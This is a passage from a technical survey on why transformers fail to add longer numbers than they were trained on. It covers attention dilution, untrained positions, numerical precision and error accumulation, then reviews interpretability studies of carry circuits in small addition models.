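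Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, in a transformer with fixed weights, changing one token other than the last moves the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length. In forward addition, however, one low digit can decide the leading digit of the answer, as in 347281 + 452753. As such sums get longer, the model's output must therefore favor the correct leading digit less strongly.

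A transformer can give the right answer with little confidence. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that decides whether a string of bits starts with 1. It had perfect accuracy in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, although its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings got longer. By contrast, transformers trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings.

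Chiang and Cholak explain the failure with a simplified head that scores the first bit c points above the rest. The head classifies every string of length n correctly only if c is greater than log(n − 1), so the gap must be about 2.2 at length 10 and 6.9 at length 1,000. If the gap is too small, the head fails when enough of the other bits differ from the first to outweigh it. A diluted digit lookup in addition might likewise be skewed towards whatever the other digits have in common, so its errors need not be random.

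Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution eventually affects every attention head that looks at the whole input, in any transformer with continuous layers and a finite set of possible input features. These conditions bound the attention scores, so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

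Their measurements also suggest that dilution need not matter at the lengths used in addition experiments. They gave Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, a code file of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the spread between each attention head's highest and lowest scores. The average spread was 5.7, at which a head can put at most 7% of its weight on one token. The widest was 14.8, which allows up to 99.8%. A head with that spread could keep almost all its weight on one token in a sum of a few hundred tokens.

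### What sharper attention can repair

Multiplying the scores by log n cancels the dilution if g is at least 1, because the weight on the target becomes 1/(1 + n^(1−g)), which then doesn't fall as n grows. Models that Chiang and Cholak trained with this change were perfect on 1,000-bit strings, even after training on 10-bit strings.

Sharpening the attention of an already trained model is less effective. When Veličković and colleagues adjusted their trained model's softmax according to how spread out its attention was, accuracy on 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%. On large sets, the model sometimes gave the wrong item the highest score, and sharpening attention in those cases makes the error worse.

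Results from larger models are also mixed. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), log scaling raised accuracy on inputs of 16,000 tokens from 92% to 98% when the model had to retrieve an item from among several keys. On variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments, accuracy rose only from 17% to 19%. Carrying resembles the second task more than the first, so sharper lookups may not fix carrying errors. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single scaling factor cannot suit every head, because heads differ in how sharp their attention needs to be.

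Other remedies change the architecture. Sparse attention can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), it scored 96.4% on reversing sequences four times longer than those in training, while softmax scored 0%. However, every method failed at sorting beyond that length. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) keeps softmax and then uses a normalization step to rescale the weakened signal.

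### Positions the model has never used

Untrained position codes cause a more abrupt failure. Some transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. If training never reaches position 17, the vector for position 17 contains no information about the task. Singh and colleagues proved this for their copying task. As expected, accuracy fell to about 7% as soon as inputs passed the training limit of 16 tokens; guessing would give 5%. Stretching or rescaling the trained position vectors did not help.

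A two-layer model that had to copy a whole sequence failed in the same way, token by token, staying accurate at trained positions and guessing at later ones. When adding numbers, such a model would write the first part of its answer correctly and start making errors at a fixed position. The errors would appear first at the units end if the output is in forward order, and in the leading digits if it is reversed.

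Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting their training sums at random. Index hints can still cause the same problem, because a marker that never appears in training is as uninformative to the model as an unused position vector.

Rotary codes depend only on the distance between tokens, so a head that has learned to attend a certain distance back still does so in longer texts. This suits copying from a fixed distance but not plain addition, because the correct distances change with the length of the numbers. In forward output with room for a leading digit, the matching operand digits are 12 and 23 tokens back in a 10-digit sum, but 13 and 25 tokens back in an 11-digit sum. A model that used the old distances on the longer sum would add correctly but use the wrong digits, taking the second operand's digit from one column too far to the right and the first operand's from two. An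 experimenter could detect this from the answers alone by checking whether they match a sum of shifted digits.

Position codes can also be too similar to each other. Singh and colleagues tested a scheme, modelled on the T5 language model, in which all distances beyond a certain point share one learned value. A head with this scheme could not use position to tell apart operand digits beyond that point. In the copying task, the target was close by and the head still selected the right distance, but accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on longer sequences because the shared value made attention dilute faster than with rotary codes.

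### Limits of numerical precision

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. Theorists call this fixed precision. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) defines it as drawing every weight and intermediate value from one finite set and rounding each result to a value in that set. For example, bfloat16, a common format for language models, can represent every whole number up to 256 but rounds 257 to 256. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) notes that a neuron cannot store the input length with a constant number of bits, but can if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length.

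Models can spread a position over many neurons, so 256 is not a general limit on length. Precision matters more for procedures that rely on counting, such as the forward-addition program, which counts columns from the left. Softmax attention computes averages, so it represents a count of k among n tokens as the fraction k/n, and neighbouring counts differ by only 1/n.

Chiang and Cholak used such a fraction in a hand-built transformer for parity, and found that accuracy was extremely sensitive to the weight that computes the fraction. For example, if the weight is 1% too large, a count of k comes out as 1.01k, which rounds to the wrong whole number once k exceeds 50. A forward-addition model that counted like this would start sending carries to the wrong column after about 50 columns, even when the carry had no nines to cross. The errors would begin towards the right-hand end, where the counts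 are highest. The reversed program would not have this problem because it does not count.

### Small errors over a long answer

Even if the chance of a wrong digit stays constant, longer answers have more chances for error. If each digit is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all n+1 digits in the sum of two n-digit numbers are correct with probability p^(n+1). At 99.9% per digit, that gives 95% exact match for 50-digit numbers and 90% for 100-digit numbers. Exact match would fall to 50% at about 690 digits, or at about 6,900 if per-digit accuracy rose to 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same calculation for long tasks in general, but finds that the accuracy of language models does not stay constant from step to step.

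Errors in addition are not fully independent either. If a reversed-output model uses the previous-column shortcut and writes a 9 instead of a 0 in a column that sums to 9, it will miss the carry into the next column. If that column also sums to 9, the model writes another 9 and the error continues. At the first column with any other sum, the digit is off by one, but the carry out of that column is correct, so the error stops. In random sums, nine columns in ten stop the error, but in a hard-carry sum a single error can make every later digit wrong. Per-digit accuracy would therefore be worse on long carry chains even if the model were no more likely to make the first mistake.

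Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the assumption of independent errors on three large language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Accuracy did not follow the independent formula, so Raju and Netrapalli proposed a different one. In their account, attention to irrelevant tokens adds small errors to the model's internal state, and the output changes only when the total crosses a threshold. The probability of a completely correct answer at length c is

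a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong outputs. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, it predicts 98% accuracy at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. An independent-error curve that also gives 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accumulated noise therefore produces a plateau followed by a steep fall.

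The formula fitted the addition accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek R1, but it did not fit that of Gemini Pro at all, which varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different algorithms for different lengths. When they gave it a digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula. This is only indirect support for their suspicion, because they did not examine the model's internal computation. The fit also cannot confirm the proposed cause, because a version of the formula that assumes uncorrelated attention errors fits about as well. The experiment does not test extrapolation, since the lengths of the sums in these models' training data are unknown.

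### Occasional failures of memory

To carry, the model must remember one bit, which stays the same through columns that sum to 9. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of memory on its own. Their sequences contain instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last bit written. They trained transformers on 512-token sequences in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on sequences of the same length in which 98% or 10% were "ignore".

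The transformers made occasional errors on both tests, and the error rate varied between training runs. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory at every token, made no errors in any of its 100 runs. Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the transformers looked back only a fixed distance, as a limited-lookahead rule does. A model that did so would have to guess on most of the sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions, but the transformers usually answered these correctly. They also made mistakes when the relevant bit was nearby, which a fixed window cannot explain.

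Encouraging sharper attention during training cut errors tenfold but did not eliminate them. Some models attended sharply to the wrong token. One model trained on 500-token sequences attended to the right token early in an 834-token sequence, then drifted to irrelevant ones. Adding the rare patterns to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no detected errors. Balanced carry training may have helped Zhou and colleagues' forward models for the same reason.

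### Telling the causes apart

These mechanisms predict different errors in addition:

| Cause | Which sums fail | What the wrong answers look like |
|---|---|---|
| Diluted attention | More and more sums as length grows, with or without carry chains | Wrong digits in any column |
| Untrained positions or markers | Sums that extend past a fixed limit | Correct digits up to the limit, guesses after it |
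| Misaligned operands | Sums longer than those in training | Correct additions of digits from the wrong columns |
| Imprecise counting | Sums with too many columns to count accurately | Carries in the wrong column, even short ones |
| Independent slips | More sums as length grows | Isolated wrong digits in varying places |
| Unreliable carry memory | Some sums with chains, differing between training runs | Occasional missing or false carries |
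| Limited lookahead | Every sum with a chain beyond the limit, even at trained lengths | Missing carries beyond the limit |

The most useful experiment for distinguishing a degraded algorithm from a limited-lookahead rule varies the length of the carry chain independently of the length of the numbers. For example, an experimenter could take a 10-digit sum with a chain of five nines and add random columns around the chain until the sum has 50 digits, without changing the chain or creating other long ones. A limited-lookahead rule would treat the chain the same way in both sums. A degraded algorithm would handle it correctly in the short sum and fail more often in the long one. It would also make more errors on 50-digit sums with no chains, unless only its carry mechanism had degraded.

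The reverse experiment keeps the numbers at a trained length and extends the carry chain. Errors on every chain beyond a certain number of nines indicate limited lookahead, while scattered errors on only some long chains fit an unreliable memory better. If sharpening a trained model's attention restores its accuracy on long sums, that is causal evidence for dilution. If it doesn't, dilution is still possible, because the target may no longer have the highest attention score.

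### Does any transformer have a length-independent procedure?

If a true carry algorithm must work on inputs of every length, no transformer with finite precision uses one, whatever it has learned. Such a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of positions, and its attention weights shrink as the input grows. Hahn also notes that for any fixed maximum length, someone can build a transformer that makes no errors within it, so perfect accuracy up to some length does not show which procedure a model uses.

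A standard 64-bit adder in a computer has the same limitation. It cannot hold a 65-bit answer, but it still applies a general carry rule to every bit. We learn more by asking whether a transformer uses the same computation at different lengths, and what eventually makes it fail, than by asking whether it can add numbers of any length. "Length-independent" then describes the procedure that the model approximates, while the maximum usable length depends on the hardware and the weights. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) similarly studies models with fixed precision, which can express less than models whose precision grows with length, because computable bounds on the necessary training length are impossible in general for the more expressive models.

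This reply may be too permissive, since a limited-lookahead rule could also be described as a carry algorithm with a short range. Consider a head that searches for the nearest column that does not sum to 9. Suppose a column's score drops by 1 for each step of distance and by another 12 if the column sums to 9. When a carry must cross more than 12 columns that sum to 9, the nearest of them outscores the column the head should select. This limit is the same in 20-digit and 200-digit sums. Multiplying all the scores by log n would not change their order, so sharper attention would not extend the range. The head therefore has limited lookahead, although it resembles a general search.

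To attribute a failure to something other than the carry rule, an experimenter should be able to remove the suspected limit without changing how the model carries. Running the model with more precise arithmetic or sharper attention can provide such a test. Untrained positions are harder to repair, as Singh and colleagues' failed adjustments show. Training the missing positions can restore accuracy, but it may also teach the model a different way to carry, so the experimenter would need to run the same ablations and activation patches before and after training to check that the carry computation has not changed.

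## Circuits in models trained on one fixed length

Comparing how a model adds short and long numbers requires understanding how it adds numbers of one length. The most detailed analyses are of small transformers trained and tested on only one length. These analyses cannot establish whether a carry rule extrapolates to longer numbers, but they show how a transformer can resolve a carry before writing the first digit, and how much of the mechanism depends on each digit's position in the text.

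### A one-layer model that carries across one nine

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes the internals of a transformer with one layer and three attention heads. The model adds two five-digit numbers and writes a six-digit answer from the leftmost digit to the rightmost. Shorter numbers get leading zeros, so each place, such as the hundreds, always occupies the same position in the text. The model trained on about 1.8 million of the ten billion possible sums, with more long carry chains than random sums would contain.

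The model computes each answer digit separately, just before writing it. When Quirke and Barez removed the output of all the attention heads at one token position, usually only one answer digit was wrong. At the position that predicts the thousands digit, 85 test sums had only that digit wrong, and no other pattern of errors occurred more than five times. Removing the heads' output at positions before the equals sign made almost no difference, so the model does no useful computation while it reads the numbers.

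For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns. One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of their sum. Another distinguishes whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. The third detects only whether the tens column creates a carry. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suppose, but did not test, that the feed-forward layer has memorised the right answer digit for each one. They do have causal evidence for the head that adds the column. On sums without carries, ablating it raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

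This arrangement can carry across one column that sums to 9, but not two. The model handles 45 + 55, where the carry from the units crosses one such column, but does badly on 445 + 555, where the carry has to cross two. It computes the thousands digit of that answer from only the hundreds and tens columns. Both sum to 9, so neither creates a carry on its own, and the model misses the carry that starts in the units. The pseudocode that Quirke and Barez wrote for the model would therefore give 0 instead of 1000.

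The architecture helps explain the limit. A first-layer head's attention is computed before the model has added any digits, so the head cannot skip columns that sum to 9. It has to read fixed columns, and three heads that each read one column cover only three.

One published error does not fit the pseudocode. For 555 + 446, the pseudocode would give 0001, but the wrong answer mentioned in the first section is 0901. A rule would give 0901 if it could not carry a one through even a single column whose digits sum to nine.

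### Do the failures match the formula?

If the one-layer model follows its pseudocode, it has a limited-lookahead rule with r = 1, and the formula from the first section predicts how often it should fail. For n = 5 the prediction is

(5 − 1 − 1) × 0.45 × 0.1² = 1.35%,

or 13,500 errors per million random sums. The formula is exact here, because five columns have room for only one carry-creating column with two nines directly above it.

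*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025), a later version of the paper that supplied the three column labels in the first section, lists a one-layer, three-head, five-digit model with 12,621 errors per million, or 1.26%. A rule that could not carry across any nines would fail on about 17% of random sums, and one that could carry across two would fail on 0.09%. The observed rate is close to the prediction for a rule that can carry across one nine.

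The comparison assumes that the test sums were random, but the paper does not specify how they were chosen. The training data was enriched with rare cases. A test set enriched the same way would contain more long chains and should have produced more errors than the formula predicts. This suggests that the test sums were random, but the inference assumes the rule that the comparison is supposed to check.

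Even if the sums were random, the match would not be exact, because the gap is 879 in a million sums and chance would typically shift the count by only about 115. The model may do slightly better than its pseudocode on the top digits. Quirke and Barez noticed that the ten-thousands digit gets more processing than the others, but they could not work out how the model uses the extra processing. The match is suggestive, but longer sums would test it better, since the same rule should fail on 3.6% of random 10-digit sums and 5.7% of random 15-digit sums. Quirke and Barez trained one-layer models at both lengths and saw the same attention pattern, but they published the models' losses, not their error rates.

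### Resolving a run of nines before the first digit

Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to improve the one-layer model. Adding more long carry chains to the training data made learning faster but did not lower the final loss. Using four or five heads instead of three did not help, nor did adding extra tokens between the question and the answer. Two layers with two heads each were not enough, but three heads per layer were enough, and two five-digit models of this shape made no errors per million test sums.

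So a short lookahead can have different causes. Changing the training data was enough to make Zhou and colleagues' six-layer forward models succeed on long chains. The one-layer model already had enriched data but had too few layers to handle them.

The two-layer models write forward output, so they must settle every carry that could reach the leading digit before writing it. Quirke and colleagues describe their procedure with three functions. One sorts each column into the three classes from the first section, according to whether it creates a carry, passes one on or stops one. Another function combines a column's class with the result for the column below. Working upwards from the units, the combined results give the resolved carry, meaning the carry that actually leaves each column:

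R(i) = 1 if column i creates a carry, or if it passes one on and R(i−1) = 1; otherwise R(i) = 0.

Below the units, R is 0. The third function keeps the last digit of each column sum, and the answer then follows as in school addition. The sum 47281 + 52753 = 100034 works out like this:

| | 10,000s | 1,000s | 100s | 10s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Class | passes on | passes on | passes on | creates | stops |
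| Resolved carry out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit of column sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The resolved carry out of the ten-thousands column supplies the leading 1.

The combining function, as Quirke and colleagues define it, must start at the units column. It has only two outputs, so if it combined two columns that each sum to nine before the lower columns were resolved, it would output "no carry" and lose any carry from below. The three-valued rule in the first section avoids this by keeping "passes on" as a third output.

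### Where the five-digit model does the work

In this paper, a node is one attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. One five-digit model uses 36 nodes at nine positions. Unlike the one-layer model, it starts computing before the equals sign. It computes the class of the hundreds column at the hundreds digit of the second number, where both digits of that column first become available, and does the same for the tens and units. It computes the classes of the thousands and ten-thousands columns at the equals sign, just in time to predict the leading digit.

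Several kinds of evidence support this map. Ablating a head at the units digit of the second number damages the top four answer digits but not the last two, as expected if the head provides a carry from the units column that may affect higher columns. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's internal states vary most, adds correlational evidence, since the outputs of several heads fall into three clusters that match the three classes. Quirke and colleagues also used activation patching on individual heads. For example, the head at the tens digit responded to the two tens digits, and its output changed the top three answer digits when the tens column's carry changed.

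Patching also showed that when the model is about to write the hundreds digit, it checks again whether the two tens digits create a carry by themselves, even though it has already computed the resolved carry. It uses the earlier result only where that differs from the new check. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned the simple check early in training, when it was enough for about 90% accuracy, and later added the correction.

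The patching results show which column each head depends on and which answer digits it affects, but not how the model combines the classes, which is the step that matters most for long chains. A first-layer head can read only the raw tokens, not a class that another position is computing in the same layer. The model must therefore combine classes from different positions in the second layer, although the published account places some of the combining in first-layer heads. Quirke and colleagues claim only that patching confirmed some aspects of the calculation. They also adjusted their description to fit the experimental results after abandoning two earlier hypotheses, so its agreement with those results is not independent confirmation.

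The formula for R also cannot describe the actual order of the model's computation. The formula takes one step per column, but a two-layer model has only two rounds of attention before it must write the leading digit, so it has to merge the steps somehow. It could score each column +1 if it creates a carry, 0 if it passes one on and −1 if it stops one, then add the scores with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from right to left. Each weight is larger than the sum of the lower ones, so the total is positive exactly when the highest column that does not sum to 9 creates a carry. In the example above, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so a carry reaches the leading digit.

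Nobody has shown that the models do this, but the possibility matters for extrapolation. Such a circuit would carry correctly through every possible chain in a five-digit sum but would have no trained weight for a sixth column. At 15 digits, the top weight would have to be 16,384 times the bottom one, compared with 16 times at five digits, so the circuit would need much finer precision.

### From five digits to fifteen

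Quirke and colleagues trained 15 two-layer addition models, each on one length between 5 and 15 digits, with different random seeds and optimizers. They then wrote an automated search for the nodes that perform each sub-task. For each node, the search checks which digits it reads, which answer digits the model gets wrong after ablating it, and how difficult a sum must be before the ablation causes errors. The search found all the required sub-tasks in all 15 models, including assigning a class to every column before the model outputs the first answer digit. Quirke and colleagues conclude that the models share one algorithm.

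The table lists most of these models and the number of nodes each one uses. Its last column applies the lookahead formula to a rule that can cross at most five nines.

| Digits | Attention-head nodes used | Feed-forward nodes used | Errors per million | Expected errors per million, lookahead of five nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (two models) | 22 and 30 | 15 and 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 31 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
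| 8 | 35 | 22 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 54 | 27 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 44 | 28 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 56 | 29 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 50 | 33 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 13 | 66 | 31 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 68 | 35 | 199 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 93 | 58 | 10 | 4.1 |

The evidence for exact carrying is good at five digits. A carry in a five-digit sum can pass through at most four columns whose digits sum to nine. A rule that handled only three would make about 45 errors per million random sums, but the models made no errors.

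The models trained on 11, 12 and 13 digits are harder to judge. Their error counts are about what either a rule with a lookahead of five nines or an exact carry circuit that very rarely fails would produce, and are too small to distinguish the two. The enriched training data make a short lookahead less likely than training on random sums would. Quirke and colleagues also built test sums by hand to cover the edge cases, but their table of errors doesn't count the longest chains separately. A hard-carry test at each length would show which explanation is right.

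The number of head nodes rises from 22 in one of the five-digit models to 93 at 15 digits. This is weak evidence for a new circuit at every length, because a node is a head at a particular position, and each of these models has only six attention heads. If a model applied the same head in the same way to every column, tripling the number of columns would triple the number of nodes. The count rises about fourfold from one five-digit model and threefold from the other, though those two models have the same architecture and random seed and differ only in how long they trained.

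The arrangement of the sub-tasks is more informative than their number. In one six-digit model, a single first-layer head finds the class of the hundreds, thousands, tens and ten-thousands columns, in that order, at four successive tokens. Other heads handle the units and the hundred-thousands. No obvious rule connects the token to the column, so this arrangement doesn't indicate which token would handle a seventh column. Once the model starts on the answer digits, however, the same head moves down one column with each token, a regular pattern that could in principle continue in a longer sum.

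### A circuit for three digits

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in a different kind of transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The models output all three answer digits at once, at three equals signs, so they cannot use answer digits they have already written. Kruthoff trained six two-layer models on 30% of all three-digit sums with a total below 1,000, and all six reached perfect accuracy on sums of that length.

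In the first layer, each digit attends to the digit of the same place value in the other number, so the attention forms a staircase pattern. The layer adds the information it collects to what is already at that position, which then holds information about both digits. After this layer, the models' internal states fall into three groups, depending on whether the column's digits sum to 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more. Quirke and colleagues found the same three classes, but the evidence here comes only from principal component analysis.

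In the second layer, one head brings the current column's information to the answer position and another brings in information from the column to its right. Kruthoff calls the latter the decision head, because it helps to determine whether a carry is due. The final feed-forward layer then adds the 1. Ablating each part gave these results, averaged over the six models:

| Answer digit | Type of sum | Carry due? | Correct without the decision head | Correct without the final feed-forward layer |
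|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | No column creates a carry | No | 52% | 90% |
| Hundreds | Only the tens create a carry | Yes | 100% | 14% |
| Hundreds | The units create a carry and the tens sum to 9 | Yes | 100% | 12% |
| Tens | No column creates a carry | No | 31% | 95% |
| Tens | The units create a carry | Yes | 100% | 10% |

Nearly all the wrong digits were wrong by exactly one. Without the feed-forward layer, the models computed the column sum but usually left out the carry. Without the decision head, they added every carry that was due and many that were not. In one model, Kruthoff removed only the neurons in the final feed-forward layer that were more active on carry sums than on sums without carries, about 86 of the 128. The model then got every digit right where no carry was due and every digit one too low where a carry was due.

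This is strong causal evidence that the layer adds the carry. The result for the decision head is less certain. Kruthoff ablated components by setting their output to zero, a value the rest of the model may rarely receive. The models' tendency to add a carry without the head may reflect how the later layer responds to that unusual input. Accuracy on sums without carries also varied widely between the six models.

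The circuit's location varies between models. In one model trained on less data, the first layer already moved information between columns. In three-layer models, Kruthoff found no single decision head, and heads in the second and third layers seemed to share the job. Models that write one digit at a time had the same main parts, including a decision head and a feed-forward layer that adds the carried 1.

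A three-digit sum below 1,000 is also a very easy test of carrying. A carry can pass through at most one column, when the units create it and the tens digits sum to nine and pass it on to the hundreds. The pseudocode of the one-layer, five-digit model would get every such sum right, even though it fails on more than one in a hundred random five-digit sums. Perfect accuracy on these three-digit sums therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle longer chains of carries.

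Kruthoff also examined a four-digit model, in which a carry can cross two nines. This model was also perfectly accurate, so its lookahead can't be limited to one nine, though it could still have a longer limit. The roles of its components were even clearer, since removing the final feed-forward layer left every digit that should have received a carry exactly one too low.

### What a patch has to hold fixed

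Ablation shows that a component matters for carrying, but it is harder to show that the component's state conveys the carry, as a study of multiplication illustrates. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. Their best model, trained with a space token between digits, got 89% of the products right, compared with 1% for a model trained without the spaces.

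Researchers suspected that the space before each answer digit holds the carry into that column, so they copied the model's internal state at that space from one multiplication into another. They paired multiplications that had different carries but, as nearly as possible, the same column sum, because without this matching, differences in the column sum obscured the effect of the carry. Copying the state at the space before the thousands digit changed that digit to the value implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases.

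Satariyan and colleagues point out that the matching leaves an ambiguity. If both examples have the same column sum, patching produces the same digit whether the state holds only the carry or the column sum plus the carry. Distinguishing the two requires examples whose column sums have different last digits.

The same test is easy to design for addition. In the source sum, for example, one column could add up to 4 and receive a carry, so its answer digit is 5. The experimenter copies the state in question into a sum where that column adds up to 7 and receives no carry. The answer digit should then change from 7 to 8 if the state holds only the carry, and to 5 if it holds the column's finished result.

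The ambiguity is less serious for the early nodes in Quirke and colleagues' five-digit model. One node at the units digit of the second number affects four answer digits in higher columns, and the finished result for a single column would not explain that. The test would be more useful for states near the end of a model, where the model combines the carry and the column sum. Copying the whole last-layer state at the position that predicts a digit always transfers the digit, whatever the model did earlier.

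### One algorithm or one circuit per length?

These circuits have two possible interpretations. Transformers may learn the same algorithm whatever length they are trained on, but lay it out differently. Or each model may learn a circuit specific to its training length, and the circuits look alike because they solve the same problem.

The 15 two-layer models of Quirke and colleagues support the first reading. They differed in length, seed and optimizer, yet all had the same sub-tasks. Their circuits varied in which heads did the early work, whether one or two heads added a column, and whether there was a redundant check for simple carries, but the same three carry classes described all of them. Kruthoff also found these classes in models with a different architecture.

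The sub-tasks also survived further training. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an addition model into a larger model and trained it mainly on subtraction. In one such model, 42 of the 48 copied nodes were still used for addition. Many were now used for subtraction as well, so a node's label may not describe everything it does.

But the models share these sub-tasks partly because they are accurate. Any model that always writes the correct leading digit must distinguish between columns that create a carry, columns that pass one on and columns that stop one, because each class affects that digit differently. Quirke and Barez designed their original list of sub-tasks to describe "what any algorithm must do if it is to perform addition correctly". Finding the three classes is still informative about how the models represent columns, since a model could have kept all 19 possible column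 sums until the end, as one of the abandoned hypotheses proposed. It does not show whether the procedure works at any length or only for five columns.

The positions of the sub-tasks favour the second reading. When a model is trained on a single length with leading zeros, every place value has a fixed position, so the model never has to learn a general way of aligning digits. In a five-digit sum, the twelfth token is the equals sign, where the model finds the classes of the top two columns. In a six-digit sum, the twelfth token is the tens digit of the second number. A head that relies on position would act there too early, before the units digit of the second number has appeared.

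No one has directly tested either reading in these models. The two papers by Quirke and co-authors report results only at the length each model was trained on. Kruthoff tested the three-digit models on six-digit sums, and they failed dramatically; models did well on six digits only when their training included some six-digit examples. This failure does not show that the carry mechanism itself is limited to three digits, because the longer sums also put digits in positions the models had never used.

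The test proposed in the first section, which applies the same interventions to short and long sums, could distinguish these explanations even in a model that does not extrapolate, if researchers trained it on several lengths. If a state copied from a five-digit sum produces the right carry in an eight-digit one, the model reuses one mechanism. If the copied state has no effect, the model has probably learned several circuits that compute the same thing.

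## Circuits in standard transformers that add longer numbers

Some transformers with a fixed stack of layers can add longer numbers than they were trained on, and researchers have examined the internal workings of a few. To succeed, such a model must align digits and handle carries at lengths absent from its training data. The evidence that these models learn a general method for aligning digits is considerably stronger than the evidence that they learn a general carry rule, and an experiment that supports one often does not test the other.

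### Training on a few longer sums

Kruthoff's original models, trained on three-digit sums, failed on six-digit sums, which put digits in positions not used in training. For a fairer test, Kruthoff trained new two-layer models on three-digit sums in a six-digit layout, with three leading zeros in each number. These models did not extrapolate either. One got about 20% of six-digit sums right after 500 passes through the training data, but only 2% after 1,000.

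At the halfway point, this model had most of the parts for aligning digits, but its carry mechanism was less complete. In all six columns, each digit attended to the matching digit in the other number, and a second-layer head moved information from each column to the next higher one. The model's internal states separated clearly by carry class in the three trained columns but not in the three new ones, and the final feed-forward layer did not yet have a clear role in adding the carried 1. With further training, the attention patterns in the new columns deteriorated.

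Even the six-column attention pattern is weak evidence that the model can align digits in numbers of any length, because a digit's partner in this layout is always seven tokens away. With rotary position encodings, an attention head that learns this distance from the three lower columns will also apply it in the upper three, but the distance would be eleven in a ten-digit layout.

Kruthoff could not explain why accuracy fell, but the padding is a likely cause. In every training sum, the three leading columns are 0 + 0 and their answer digits are 0, so training rewards a model that always writes 0 there.

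Adding 100 random six-digit sums to the 150,150 three-digit sums in the training set raised the model's exact match on six-digit sums to 93%. This technique, known as priming, gives weaker evidence than extrapolation because the model has trained on the length at which it is tested. The model also trained on those 100 sums in each of 1,000 passes, so it had 100,000 chances to learn that the upper columns matter.

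Priming shows that the model shares some of what it learns between columns. A hundred random sums leave out more than a third of the possible digit pairs in a column such as the thousands, so to reach 93% accuracy the model must have reused what it had learned about adding digits in the lower columns.

The 93% result does not show that the primed model can carry any further than a three-digit sum requires. Kruthoff's three-digit sums never make a carry cross more than one nine, and only about one or two in a hundred random six-digit sums contain a carry that crosses two. A rule that carried across one nine and no further would fail on only 1% to 2% of random test sums.

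The primed model's carry step had also changed. Removing the final feed-forward layer made the three-digit models omit the carried 1s. In the primed model, removing that layer damaged nearly everything except the carries into the top three columns, which depended instead on an attention head in the first layer. The same ablation therefore affected the old and new columns differently, which is evidence against a single carry computation for both.

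Kruthoff also took the unprimed model from halfway through its training and trained it for 50 more passes on 500 six-digit sums. It then scored 94% on six-digit sums and 97% on three-digit ones. The norm of its weights, a measure of their overall size, rose only from about 481 to 482, which Kruthoff took as a sign that the necessary parts were already in place. But weights can change a lot without changing their norm, so this does not rule out substantial relearning.

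Priming was much less effective in Kruthoff's models that write one digit at a time. With 500 six-digit examples, accuracy on six-digit sums reached only 59%, and accuracy on three-digit sums fell.

### Giving matching digits the same position number

Other researchers got models to extrapolate without long training examples by building the alignment into the input. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave digits of the same place value the same position number. In 381 + 619 = 1000, for example, all three units digits might get 8, the tens digits 7 and the hundreds digits 6, while the leading 1 of the answer gets 5. The starting number varies at random during training, so even short sums train every position vector up to a chosen maximum. The models write the answer in reverse, and leading zeros make the operands equal in length.

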